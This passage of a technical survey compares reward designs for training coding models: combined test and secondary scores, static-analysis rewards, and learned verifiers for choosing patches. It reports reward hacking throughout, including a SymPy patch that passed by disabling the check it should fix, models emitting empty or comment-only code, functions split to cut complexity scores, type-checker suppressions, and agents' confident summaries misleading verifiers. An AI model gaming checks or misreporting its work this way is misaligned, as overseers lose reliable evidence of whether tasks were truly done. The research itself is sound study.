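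A gate does not limit the score's influence when every patch in a group passes. If four of eight passing patches score 0.50 and the other four score 0.52, their advantages are again −1 and +1. Fan and colleagues count this as a benefit, because the group would otherwise provide no training signal and the score can reward better reasoning among correct answers. This holds only if the score differences reflect real differences in quality. Because all the patches pass, a scoring mistake is likely to do less harm than in an all-fail group.

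A heavily weighted secondary score can give a correct program a negative advantage. Suppose seven of eight programs pass, six with a reasoning score of 0.9 and one with 0.1. Leaving out the format point, the six programs each get a reward of 1.9, the seventh gets 1.1, and the failing program gets 0. The mean is 1.56, so the passing program with weak reasoning has an advantage of −0.72 after dividing by the standard deviation. Weighting the reasoning score by less than 1/6 would prevent this in groups of eight with at least one failure.

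A gate gives no help on tasks that the policy never solves. This may be why the 7B model scored 9.7% on LiveCodeBench's hard problems both with and without the reasoning score, even though it improved on the easy and medium ones. Fan and colleagues limited outputs to about 4,000 tokens and trained no model above 7 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the gate works for agents with long trajectories.

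### Ranking within test outcomes

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, wanted to learn from all-fail groups without letting a failing answer overtake a passing one. Their method, HERO, splits each group into passes and failures and rescales the second score within each part:

failing: reward = −α + 2α × (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

passing: reward = 1 − β + 2β × (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

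The lowest and highest values of s are those among rollouts with the same result. For problems whose answers are easy to check, α and β are both 0.05, so failures get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passes between 0.95 and 1.05. For example, three failures with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 get rewards of −0.05, 0 and 0.05. Because the method rescales scores, it also works with reward models whose scores have no upper limit.

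HERO still amplifies trivial differences between scores. In the all-fail group with scores of 0.50 and 0.52, the rewards become −0.05 and 0.05, which normalisation turns into advantages of −1 and +1. Dropping the division by the standard deviation would help less than it does with a plain sum, because HERO has already widened the gap from 0.02 to 0.10.

HERO also has a multiplier that gives more influence to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. The printed formula applies it to the reward, but every rollout in a group has the same multiplier, so standard GRPO normalisation would cancel it, just as it cancels w in an all-fail group. The multiplier can make a difference only if it is applied to the advantage after normalisation or if training leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Tao and colleagues do report that it helps, by 1.2 points on problems that are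 easy to check and 3.8 on ones that are hard to check.

HERO was tested mainly on mathematics, where R is the verdict of a program that compares the final answer with a reference. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with HERO on easily checked problems averaged 62.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 58.3% when trained on the checker alone and 56.4% when trained on the reward model alone. Plain weighted sums of the two scored between 55.9% and 58.7% depending on the weight, which is at best about the same as the checker alone. However, the raw scores of this reward model can average more than 30 during training, so without rescaling they would outweigh the checker even at a weight of 0.1. Part of HERO's advantage over the sums could therefore come from rescaling the scores.

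Gains may be smaller for code. Mathematical checkers often reject correct answers in an unusual format. One checker that Tao and colleagues examined recognised only 38.6% of the correct answers on a set of problems chosen for being hard to check. An all-fail group in mathematics can therefore contain correct answers that a reward model can pick out. Tao and colleagues also found that graded scores helped more among failures than among passes. Tests for code reject correct patches too, but METR's maintainers found few such cases. In most all-fail groups for code, the second score would have to identify the wrong patch that is closest to right. Tao and colleagues leave tasks outside mathematics to future work.

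### Weighting by agreement with the tests

The rules so far use the second score in the same way whether or not it is reliable on the task at hand. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, measure its reliability separately in each group. (Their system is unrelated to EXECCRITIC, the test-writing system in the previous section.) They train a coder together with a critic, a learned verifier that writes a short diagnosis of each program and then predicts whether it will pass. The coder's advantage is

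advantage = A + α × rho × S

Here A is the normalised test result, S is the normalised critic score, and α is a fixed weight of 0.5. Rho is the rank correlation between the test results and the critic's scores within the group. It is positive if the critic tends to rank passing programs higher, negative if it tends to rank them lower, and near zero if the two are unrelated.

Suppose the first two of four programs pass, so R = (1, 1, 0, 0), and the critic's scores are s = (0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1). The critic ranks the third program, which fails, above the second, which passes.

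- Normalising R gives A = (1, 1, −1, −1).
- The critic's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so S = (1.37, −0.34, 0.34, −1.37).
- The ranks of s are 4, 2, 3 and 1. The tied test results share the ranks 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is about 0.45.
- The critic's term is therefore 0.5 × 0.45 × S, and the advantages come to about (1.31, 0.92, −0.92, −1.31).

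The next table gives the advantages under each rule for this group and for groups in which every rollout has the same test result and the scores are 0.50 and 0.52. The sum and the gate use a weight of 1, and the ranking rule uses α = β = 0.05.

| Rule | Two pass, two fail | All fail | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 1.00, 1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 1.29, 0.57, −0.57, −1.29 | ±1 | ±1 |
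| Gate on passing | 1.27, 0.68, −0.98, −0.98 | 0 | ±1 |
| Ranking within outcomes | 1.09, 0.90, −0.90, −1.09 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Weighting by agreement | 1.31, 0.92, −0.92, −1.31 | undefined | undefined |

Rho is undefined in the last row because a correlation requires both sets of numbers to vary, and A is zero for every program when all of them fail. Cao and He give no rule for this case, although these are the groups in which the tests provide no training signal and a second score could help most. If the training program sets rho to 0, such groups produce no update, as in test-only training. If it sets rho to 1, the scores of 0.50 and 0.52 produce advantages of −0.5 and +0.5.

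When rho exists, the critic's term is never large enough to lift a failing program above a passing one, at least with the groups of eight and α = 0.5 that Cao and He used. But rho depends on how many programs pass as well as on how good the critic is, so even a critic that ranks every passing program above every failing one has less influence on harder tasks. With such a critic, rho is 0.87 if four of the eight programs pass but 0.58 if only one does, because the other seven results are tied.

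A negative rho reverses the effect of the critic's scores instead of removing it. If the critic in the example had given the four programs 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, rho would be −0.45 and the advantages would be the same as before. The passing program that the critic scored lowest would get the largest reward. That makes sense if the critic consistently scores worse programs higher, but in a group of eight a negative correlation can easily arise by chance.

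Cao and He compared their system with test-only training on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their system averaged 48.3% over six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for test-only training. On SWE-bench Lite, its success rate was 18.3%, compared with 14.6%, a gain of 3.7 points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.5 over three training runs. The test-only baseline had twice as many rollouts per task, so the gain doesn't come from more sampling in training.

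Part of the 3.4-point gain, though, comes from how the finished system solves benchmark problems, not from the combined reward's effect on the policy. The coder writes eight programs, the critic ranks them, and the system runs the top three. If none passes, the critic's diagnosis goes back to the coder for another round, up to three rounds in all. With only one round, the average fell from 48.3% to 46.9%.

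Other variants isolate the combination rule. The average was 45.2% without the critic's term in the advantage, 46.0% with rho fixed at 1, which amounts to adding two separately normalised scores, and 48.3% with the measured rho. On these figures, most of the benefit of the critic's term comes from weighting it by agreement. Cao and He report no confidence intervals for these variants, and all of these results come from one team's preprint.

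The rule also relies on the tests being right. CodeStory's SymPy patch, which passed by disabling the check it should have repaired, would count as a success. A critic that detected this and gave the patch a low score would agree less with the tests, so rho would fall and the critic's scores would count for less on that task. With a gate, the low score would have more effect, because the patch would earn less than a passing patch that the critic rated highly.

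## What do linters and static analysers add?

Static analysers inspect code without running it, so they can report defects that no test triggers. This short Python function looks up a user in a database:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = f"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function passes a test that stores two users, Alice and Bob, and searches for Alice. But it pastes the name straight into the database command, so if someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the condition becomes true for every row and the function returns every user. A test exposes this flaw, called SQL injection, only if its author thought to try such an input. The function also lacks type annotations, so its first line doesn't show what types `db` and `name` should be.

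### What each tool computes

A linter checks code against a list of rules about likely mistakes and style. Pylint, a common linter for Python, reports problems such as undefined names, unused imports and unreachable code. `find_user` has none of these, so Pylint mainly reports that it lacks a docstring, the short description conventionally placed at the start of a Python function.

A type checker works out what kind of value each expression has and reports contradictions. With strict settings, the type checker MyPy flags the missing annotations in `find_user`. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a different error, where a function declares a temperature to be text and then divides it by a number. Python ignores annotations when it runs a program, so this function can pass tests that supply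 numbers.

Cyclomatic complexity, the best-known complexity measure, counts the independent paths through a function. In practice, this is one plus the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops. `find_user` has no decision points, so it scores 1, the best possible result, even though it has a security hole.

Security scanners look for code that an attacker could exploit. Simple ones, such as Bandit, search for risky patterns, including database commands assembled from pieces of text. They can flag `find_user`, but also a harmless function that inserts a fixed table name. Other analysers follow the data. The one that Yao and colleagues built first rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once, which makes it easier to trace where a value came from. It then looks for a path from untrusted input to a dangerous operation with no safeguard on the way.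 In `find_user`, that path runs from `name` through `query` to `db.execute`. The usual repair is to pass the name separately:

`db.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`

The database then treats the name purely as data, whatever characters it contains.

### From warnings to a number

The simplest way to convert an analyser's findings into a reward is all or nothing. Yao and colleagues give a program 1 if their detector finds no problem and 0 if it finds any, so a program with one missing annotation gets the same score as a program with twenty.

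Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, weight the findings by severity: 0.5 for a purely informative one, 1 for low severity, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If W is the total, then

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

Suppose `find_user` has one high-severity finding for the injection, one low-severity finding for the annotations and an informative one for the docstring. W is 6.5 and the score is 0.13. Repairing only the injection raises the score to 0.40, and repairing the other two as well raises it to 1. The two minor repairs add more than the important one because they come last. The formula also gives the same score, 0.17, to a program with five low-severity findings and a program with one injection.

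Because W is a total, longer programs tend to score worse. Pylint's own 0-to-10 score has the opposite bias. By default, it subtracts points based on the number of warnings per statement, with each error counting as five warnings. Four minor warnings in 20 statements give 8, and the same four in 40 statements give 9, so padding a program with harmless statements improves its score.

### Training on tests and a detector together

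Yao and colleagues call their training method REAL. Its reward is

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

and a program that doesn't run gets −1. They describe the reward as an average of the two parts, which corresponds to α = 0.5. Under that setting, a program that passes every test but contains an injection gets 0.5, and so does a clean program that runs but fails every test.

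The experiments used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of short Python tasks. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 types of security weakness, and SafeSQL consists of database queries open to injection. Both use the data-flow detector. APPS+ contains algorithmic problems and uses MyPy as the detector. The table shows the percentages of test tasks on which the 7-billion-parameter model's code passed the unit tests, satisfied the detector, and did both.

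| Training reward | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL | APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30 / 39 / 11 | 65 / 88 / 59 | 59 / 16 / 11 |
| Tests only | 78 / 35 / 29 | 87 / 6 / 4 | 67 / 15 / 12 |
| Detector only | 34 / 84 / 29 | 64 / 100 / 64 | 56 / 94 / 54 |
| Both | 76 / 83 / 62 | 86 / 100 / 86 | 67 / 92 / 62 |

Compared with tests alone, the combined reward lowered functionality by at most about two points and more than doubled the share of code that met both standards. The detector-only reward produced cleaner code that worked much less often on the two security sets. It did more harm to the smallest model. On APPS+, that model's code passed MyPy 99.8% of the time, but the share that worked fell from 20% to 4%.

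The SafeSQL column also shows that a test reward can make a quality it doesn't measure much worse, in this case security. The share of the model's queries that satisfied the detector fell from 88% before training to 6% after training on tests alone. The smaller models changed in the same direction.

In examples from different stages of training on SafeSQL, the smallest model learned to pass values separately from the query while its query still had "or" and "and" mixed up, and it corrected the logic later. The detector's part of the reward levelled off before the tests' part, as expected for the easier objective.

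The "clean" figures have a serious weakness, because the detector that supplied the reward also graded the results. A model that learned to write vulnerable code in forms the detector misses would score just as well. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They trained similar models with GRPO, using a reward that gave equal weight to test results and REAL's analyser. The 7-billion-parameter model's code passed both functional and security tests on 57.1% of held-out tasks, and the 3-billion-parameter model's did so on 38.8%. For the smaller model, the training reward kept rising while the held-out result eventually fell.

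Le and colleagues tested their own rival reward, which is based on attacking the program and examining what happens when it runs. That reward reached 68.7% and 49.3%, and adding REAL's analyser raised these figures to 70.9% and 57.3%. The analyser therefore supplied useful information, though not reliably enough on its own. Le and colleagues did not run a test-only version, so it is unclear how much the analyser adds to tests by this stricter measure.

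### A broader score, checked by people

Robeyns and Aitchison wanted to reward more than security and types. Their library combines Pylint, MyPy and Bandit with Radon (which measures complexity), a tool that finds unused code, and their own checks for flaws such as overly broad error handling. It scores a program in under a second. Standard programming benchmarks were too simple to bring out flaws such as careless password handling, so the researchers had a language model generate 200 new problems with tests.

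Their reward gives 0.2 for correct formatting, 0.3 for the share of tests passed and 0.5 for quality. Quality therefore counts 1.67 times as much as the tests, above the previous section's limit of 1 for keeping failing code from outscoring passing code. With correct formatting, `find_user` earns 0.57 if it passes all its tests and has a quality score of 0.13, while a program that fails every test but has a perfect quality score earns 0.70.

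They trained three small models with and without the quality term. The table shows results on held-out problems.

| Model | Quality, without → with | Correctness, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Correctness rose in Qwen, hardly changed in Llama and fell by almost nine points in OLMo, the weakest of the three. The way the reward is calculated could explain OLMo's drop, since a model that seldom solves a problem can get more reward by tidying its code, but a result from one small model isn't enough to establish the cause.

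To check for reward hacking, human annotators compared pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the code from the model trained with the quality term in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval: 71.6% to 84.3%). In one pair, the preferred kind of code has type annotations, no unused import and an early return for empty input.

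The annotators' preference is better evidence than the library's own score. But the Qwen model trained for quality also wrote correct code more often, which may account for some of that preference. Annotators might also have reacted to features that make code look careful, such as annotations, which the library rewards directly. They didn't have to modify the code later, so the comparison can't show whether it was easier to maintain.

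### Linting in place of testing

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) went further and replaced the test reward with Pylint's score, divided by ten and counted only if the code parsed. They trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, which start from a sequence of masked tokens and fill it in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. They also tried rewarding output from which a program could be extracted, code that parsed, and similarity to a reference solution.

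The table gives success rates in percent on HumanEval, a set of short functions, and LiveCodeBench, the set of contest problems.

| Training reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Extractable code | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Code that parses | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
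| Pylint score | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity to reference | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

With Pylint in place of tests, DiffuCoder gained 13.2 points on HumanEval but only 0.6 on LiveCodeBench. Each rollout also took about 9% less time because there were no tests to run.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the gain to a denser signal. DiffuCoder began training with almost no correct solutions to the harder problems, so in nearly every group of ten rollouts all ten failed, and the test reward gave the model nothing to learn from. Pylint's scores still vary within such a group, and some of the differences matter, because a program with an undefined name will probably crash and one without it might work. However, Pylint doesn't check whether a program does the task, and it gives full marks to a tidy program that solves the wrong problem. Its score can therefore improve correctness only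 while programs are failing because of careless errors.

Much of DiffuCoder's gain on HumanEval may have come from presenting answers reliably. The reward for extractable code gives no credit for good code, yet it raised the model's score to 65.2%, which accounts for 11.3 of the 13.2 points gained. The scoring rule may have contributed, because a task counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed. Under that rule, a model that gets the format wrong once in ten attempts would lose 27% of its tasks even if all its programs were right.

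A stronger model is unlikely to gain as much, because it already formats its answers, rarely leaves a name undefined and solves enough problems for the tests to distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones. Even in this study, Dream-Coder gained only 1.8 points on HumanEval and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench. The best reward also depended on the difficulty of the training problems. Pylint alone worked best for hard problems, while for medium ones a mixture that included tests gave the best results on LiveCodeBench.

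### How the scores go wrong

An empty file contains no injections, type errors or complicated functions, so it can score well on a reward for quality alone. In early experiments with such a reward, Yao and colleagues found that their model learned to output empty programs or only comments. Kadam reports that quality-only rewards generally lead to empty, trivial or very short code.

Splitting a function into smaller ones is a subtler loophole, because it lowers complexity scores without removing any decisions from the program. A function with eleven decision points has a complexity of 12, but splitting it into three functions with four, four and three decision points gives complexities of 5, 5 and 4. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, observed this in coding agents that received complexity warnings as they worked, with no training involved. The warnings greatly reduced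 the share of complexity concentrated in functions that scored above 10. When the researchers merged single-use functions back into their callers, only 3–46% of the improvement remained on one benchmark, depending on the model. Some of the simplification was real, since total branching fell by 14–21% in three models on another benchmark. The researchers detected no effect on correctness in any model.

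Splitting a long function is often good practice, so a reviewer might welcome some of these changes, but the score doesn't measure whether a split is helpful or arbitrary.

Security scanners also make many mistakes. Le and colleagues tested CodeQL, a widely used scanner, on code with known flaws. It missed 66% of the insecure cases and raised false alarms on 18% of the secure ones. Scanners also disagree with each other. Kadam cites a comparison in which Bandit flagged 28–46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged 9–17% of the same programs.

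If a false alarm hits every rollout in a group, it lowers all the rewards equally and has no effect on group-relative advantages. If it hits only some, training steers the policy away from a correct way of writing the code. Yao and colleagues accepted this risk and designed their detector to catch as many weaknesses as possible. Because repeated false alarms could push the policy towards defensive code that works less well, Le and colleagues penalised a program only when an attack produced an observable violation, although this lets more flaws through.

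A tool's rules can also conflict with a project's conventions. Python's `unittest` library has methods with names like `assertEqual`, while Pylint's default naming rule calls for `assert_equal`. A patch that adds a method in the library's style, as a maintainer would want, would therefore trigger a warning. Developers can avoid part of this problem by using each project's linter settings and counting only the warnings that a patch adds. The three training studies here mostly avoid it because their models wrote short, self-contained programs rather than patches to large repositories.

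### Keeping the tests as a condition

The standard way to prevent the empty-code failure is to give no reward unless the program passes the tests. REAL's weighted sum is less strict but also prevented the collapse. When no tests are available, a developer can compare the new code with what the model wrote before training. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) does this by rewarding similar length and structure, which discourages empty programs but also discourages secure solutions that need a different design.

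A test gate doesn't prevent tricks that leave the program working. A model can split a function arbitrarily, annotate every value as `Any`, or add the comment `# type: ignore` without changing the test results. Using `Any` satisfies a rule against missing annotations but gives the reader no information, and the comment suppresses MyPy's errors on that line. If a scanner misses an injection vulnerability, a program that passes the tests still gets full marks for security. Le and colleagues saw the decline in their smaller model even though tests made up half of the reward.

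A gate would also remove most of the benefit that Ouyang and colleagues saw from Pylint, because that benefit came on problems where almost every attempt failed.

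## How well can a model judge a patch without running it?

Developers usually write the tests for a fix along with the fix itself, so those tests don't exist when an agent starts on a new issue. If the agent produces eight patches, a learned verifier or judge can read them all and pick the one most likely to be right.

A model's choice among several attempts can be compared with the success rate of a single attempt, which a random pick would match, and with the share of tasks where at least one attempt is right, which is the highest score any choice could reach.

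### The YES-or-NO recipe

Most learned verifiers for repository tasks follow a recipe from Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. SWE-Gym is a set of 2,438 Python tasks with working tests, drawn from repositories that SWE-bench doesn't use. The recipe has four steps:

1. Collect trajectories. Pan and colleagues had 443 successful ones from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 875 from their own 32-billion-parameter agent.
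2. Label each trajectory by running the task's tests on its patch. The researchers matched the 1,318 successes with 1,318 failures.
3. Train a language model to read the issue and the trajectory and answer YES for a success or NO for a failure.
4. To score a new trajectory, read the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers, and compute

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, the score is 0.75. Using the probabilities instead of the answer makes it possible to rank two patches that would both get a YES.

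The agent solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. It solved 29.8% when the verifier chose from eight attempts, and 32.0% when the verifier chose from sixteen. Always choosing a correct attempt when one of the sixteen was correct would have given 42.8%, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain.

The verifier's results depended heavily on which trajectories it was trained on. A verifier trained only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at around 22%, barely better than no selection. Training on the agent's own attempts worked better, and a mixture worked best. In an experiment with a different agent framework, a 7-billion-parameter verifier stopped improving after four candidates, while a 32-billion-parameter one was still improving at eight.

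Because the labels come from tests, the verifier learns to predict whether a patch will pass the tests, which is not quite the same as whether it fixes the issue. CodeStory's SymPy patch, which disabled a check instead of repairing it, would be labeled a success, and a correct patch would be labeled a failure if its function name differed from the one in the tests. Random errors of this kind mostly add noise, but if fixes that cover only the example in the issue regularly pass the tests, the verifier learns to give such fixes high scores. Benchmark results can hide the problem because the benchmark's tests have the same kinds of error. A verifier that correctly rejects a wrong patch gets no credit if the patch passes those tests.

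### Generated tests against a learned verifier

The alternative to reading a patch is to write new tests for it. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of verifier in *R2E-Gym* and compared them on the same patches. They assembled more than 8,100 tasks from the commit histories of Python repositories, using a language model to write the issue descriptions. They trained a 32-billion-parameter agent on a subset of these tasks, and it solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. When they ran it 26 times on each task, at least one attempt succeeded on 64.4% of them, which is the highest score a verifier could reach by choosing among those attempts.

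Their test-based verifier discards any patch that passes fewer of the repository's existing tests than the best candidate does. A second agent is trained to explore the repository and write a script of ten new tests for the issue, and a patch's score is the number of these new tests it passes. The learned verifier uses the YES-or-NO recipe with a 14-billion-parameter model that takes the issue, the trajectory and the patch as input.

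Selection with tests reached 43.7%, about the same as the 42.8% reached with the learned verifier. With both verifiers, sampling more patches soon stopped helping.

On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. Many tests passed on the unrepaired code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Many others failed on the correct solution, mainly because the test itself had a bug or crashed. When every candidate gets the same result on most tests, several patches tie, and the verifier has no basis for choosing between them.

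A toxic test does more harm, because it passes wrong patches and fails correct ones. For the DeepChem bug, a test writer that misread the issue might assert that the size is still ten after the edit. Every correct patch would fail this test, and a patch that changes nothing would pass. Jain and colleagues found that toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests on a small share of tasks. Since few of the other tests distinguish between the candidate patches, one toxic test can decide the outcome.

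### What the learned verifier relies on

The learned verifier's scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so ties are unlikely. But Jain and colleagues concluded that it relies heavily on clues other than the patch, particularly the agent's stated thoughts, even though the official tests grade only the patch. When they trained another version that saw only the issue and the final patch, without the trajectory, the success rate with 26 candidates fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, and the share of attempts classified correctly fell from 71.8% to 68.0%.

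They also looked at a wrong attempt on the task sympy-24443 that the verifier had scored as correct. They measured attention, which is the weight that the model's internal calculations put on each part of the input. The two passages with the most attention were the agent's own summaries, in which the agent claimed that it had reproduced the issue, handled edge cases and found that the fix worked.

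This shows that an agent's confidence can mislead the verifier, but not how often it does. Removing the trajectory takes away both the agent's claims and real evidence, such as the output of scripts the agent ran and the code surrounding its edit. Part of the 5.2-point drop may come from losing that evidence. Attention weights also don't reliably show what determined the answer.

### Combining the two

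Jain and colleagues combined the verifiers because their weaknesses differ. Their hybrid first keeps only the n patches with the highest learned scores. It then applies the filter based on existing tests, and gives each patch that survives

score = number of generated tests passed + learned score

The learned score is at most 1, so in practice it only decides between patches that pass the same number of tests. An invented example with four patches and n = 3 shows each part at work:

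| Patch | Existing tests | New tests passed | Learned score | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | all pass | 8 | 0.81 | 8.81 |
| B (wrong) | all pass | 8 | 0.64 | 8.64 |
| C (wrong) | all pass | 9 | 0.12 | excluded |
| D (wrong) | one fails | 7 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Ranking by test results alone would put C first, although its ninth pass comes from a toxic test. D has the highest score from the learned verifier, and its trajectory ends with a confident summary. The hybrid method rejects C for its low verifier score, doesn't count the new tests for D because D breaks an existing test, and ranks A above B by verifier score.

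On the real patches, the hybrid reached 51.0%. It closed 55% of the gap between the single-attempt score and the ceiling, while each verifier alone closed less than a third. Without the first step, which keeps only the top n patches, the hybrid reached 49.8%. With the existing tests but no generated ones, it reached 47.4%.

Extra tests were also a better use of computation than extra patches. Generating 21 patches per task instead of 16 raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%, and those runs usually used less computation.

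Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) applied the same selection method to a stronger policy. DeepSWE is Qwen3-32B trained with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks, with a reward based on tests alone. It solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. Hybrid selection raised this to 57.9% with eight attempts and 59.0% with sixteen, against a ceiling of 71.0%. Allowing longer attempts, by raising the context limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, added at most two points.

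### Predicting the test report

A YES-or-NO verifier gives its verdict in a single token, without first reasoning about the code. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reasons step by step about what each test would do, writes a simulated test report, and then gives a verdict of 1 or 0. They wanted to train agents without Docker containers, which package a repository with everything it needs to run. Containers take up a lot of storage, and many repositories fail to build in them.

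The training data came from real attempts and their test results, and half of the attempts passed. A stronger model was shown each result and wrote reasoning that led to it. With 4,000 training examples, including this reasoning raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. The final models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, reached 75.4% and 77.0%.

To select a patch, Sun and colleagues query the 32-billion-parameter model three times per candidate and average the verdicts. Choosing among eight candidates this way raised their agent's success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same task set, the R2E-Gym verifier reached 59.4% and an earlier verifier from OpenHands 59.6%.

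However, the comparison is uneven because the older verifiers receive only the issue and the agent's attempt. The input that Sun and colleagues describe for their model includes the developers' patch, the hidden tests and a summary of the bug that another model wrote using both. Even with this information, the model got almost one verdict in four wrong. A new issue has no reference patch or hidden tests, so the 68.2% doesn't show what selection could achieve in practice.

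The method makes more sense for training on old issues, where the reference patch and tests exist but the repository won't build. Reinforcement learning with the simulated verdicts raised the agent's score from 52.0% to 55.0%. When Sun and colleagues used a version of the model that didn't reason before giving a verdict, the agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that the model wrongly accepted.

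### A judge with no special training

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. The model reads two trajectories side by side and rates each on a 20-point scale.

An ordinary judge returns its most probable rating, which produces many ties. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 27% of comparisons were ties. Kwok and colleagues instead average all possible ratings, weighted by probability. Suppose the judge gives one trajectory a 60% chance of a rating of 18 and a 40% chance of 14, and another a 60% chance of 18 and a 40% chance of 17. An ordinary judge rates both 18, but the weighted averages are 16.4 and 17.6.

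In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One agent succeeded after waiting five minutes for the original query to finish and comparing the two outputs. Another tested its query only on a database it had created itself, and failed. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini compare the two attempts 100 times. With ordinary ratings on a 5-point scale, Gemini favoured the correct attempt 12 times and rated the two equally 88 times. With weighted averages on the 20-point scale, it favoured the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the 88 ties at random would have given the ordinary ratings about 56 correct choices, so the weighted averages did better overall, although the ordinary ratings never favoured the wrong attempt.

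To reduce such errors, the full method repeats each comparison eight times and splits correctness into three criteria: whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. On Terminal-Bench, the method ranked 75–76% of pairs correctly with any one criterion and 78.3% with all three.

For SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among three patches per task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Opus 4.5, the best of the three, scored 76.8% alone. Selection raised this to 78.2%, a gain of seven tasks out of 500, while a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. For each task, selection required two additional attempts and at least 72 calls to the judge (three pairs of patches, three criteria and eight repetitions).

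### Why the gains shrink

The next table compares the selection results on SWE-bench Verified. For Kwok and colleagues, the single-attempt rate is the average of the three models.

| Study | Attempts | Single attempt | After selection | Ceiling | Share of gap won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% |
| Jain and colleagues (hybrid) | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
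| Together AI (hybrid) | 16 | 42.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 58% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The gap in the last row is small partly because there were only three attempts, and more would probably raise the ceiling. Selection helped somewhat weaker policies considerably. *SWE-RM* (2025) used a learned verifier to raise one from 51.6% to 62.0% and another from 67.0% to 74.6%.

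But a verifier can improve results less when the policies are strong, because selection can change the result only on tasks where some attempts pass and others fail. The three models' scores and the ceiling imply that the three patches had mixed results on between 62 and 124 of the 500 tasks.

The remaining choices are also likely to be harder. Weak agents often fail in ways that are easy to spot, such as empty patches and endless loops. A strong agent's failures are more often plausible patches that miss one case, and recognising them may take as much skill as writing the fix. A verifier has to improve along with the agent to stay useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash is older than the models whose work it judged, and a stronger judge might have closed more of the gap.

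Faulty tests, like those found in OpenAI's audit, also limit the measured gains. With such tests, a verifier that picks the better patch can score lower than one that picks the patch with the function name the tests require. As the choice of patch affects the score on fewer tasks, these cases can account for more of the difference between verifiers.

### Learning from what users keep

The developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, have tried replacing test results with evidence from real use. Their earlier verifier, called a critic, still learned from test results on SWE-Gym tasks. Unlike the standard recipe, its training passed the final result back through the trajectory step by step. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports that the critic raised the agent's success rate from 60.6% to 66.4% with five attempts.

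For the newer critic, *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used about 150,000 segments of real conversations with the agent, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished. The researchers knew whether the resulting pull request was merged for 6% of the segments and could compute code survival for 4%. Code survival is the share of the agent's added or changed lines that remain in the final merged version. If the agent wrote 40 lines and 30 remain, survival is 0.75.

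Survival is a noisy measure of correctness. Code can survive because nobody noticed a bug, or disappear because the user changed their mind. But survival can be measured separately for each piece of work, while a merge gives the same label to everything in the pull request.

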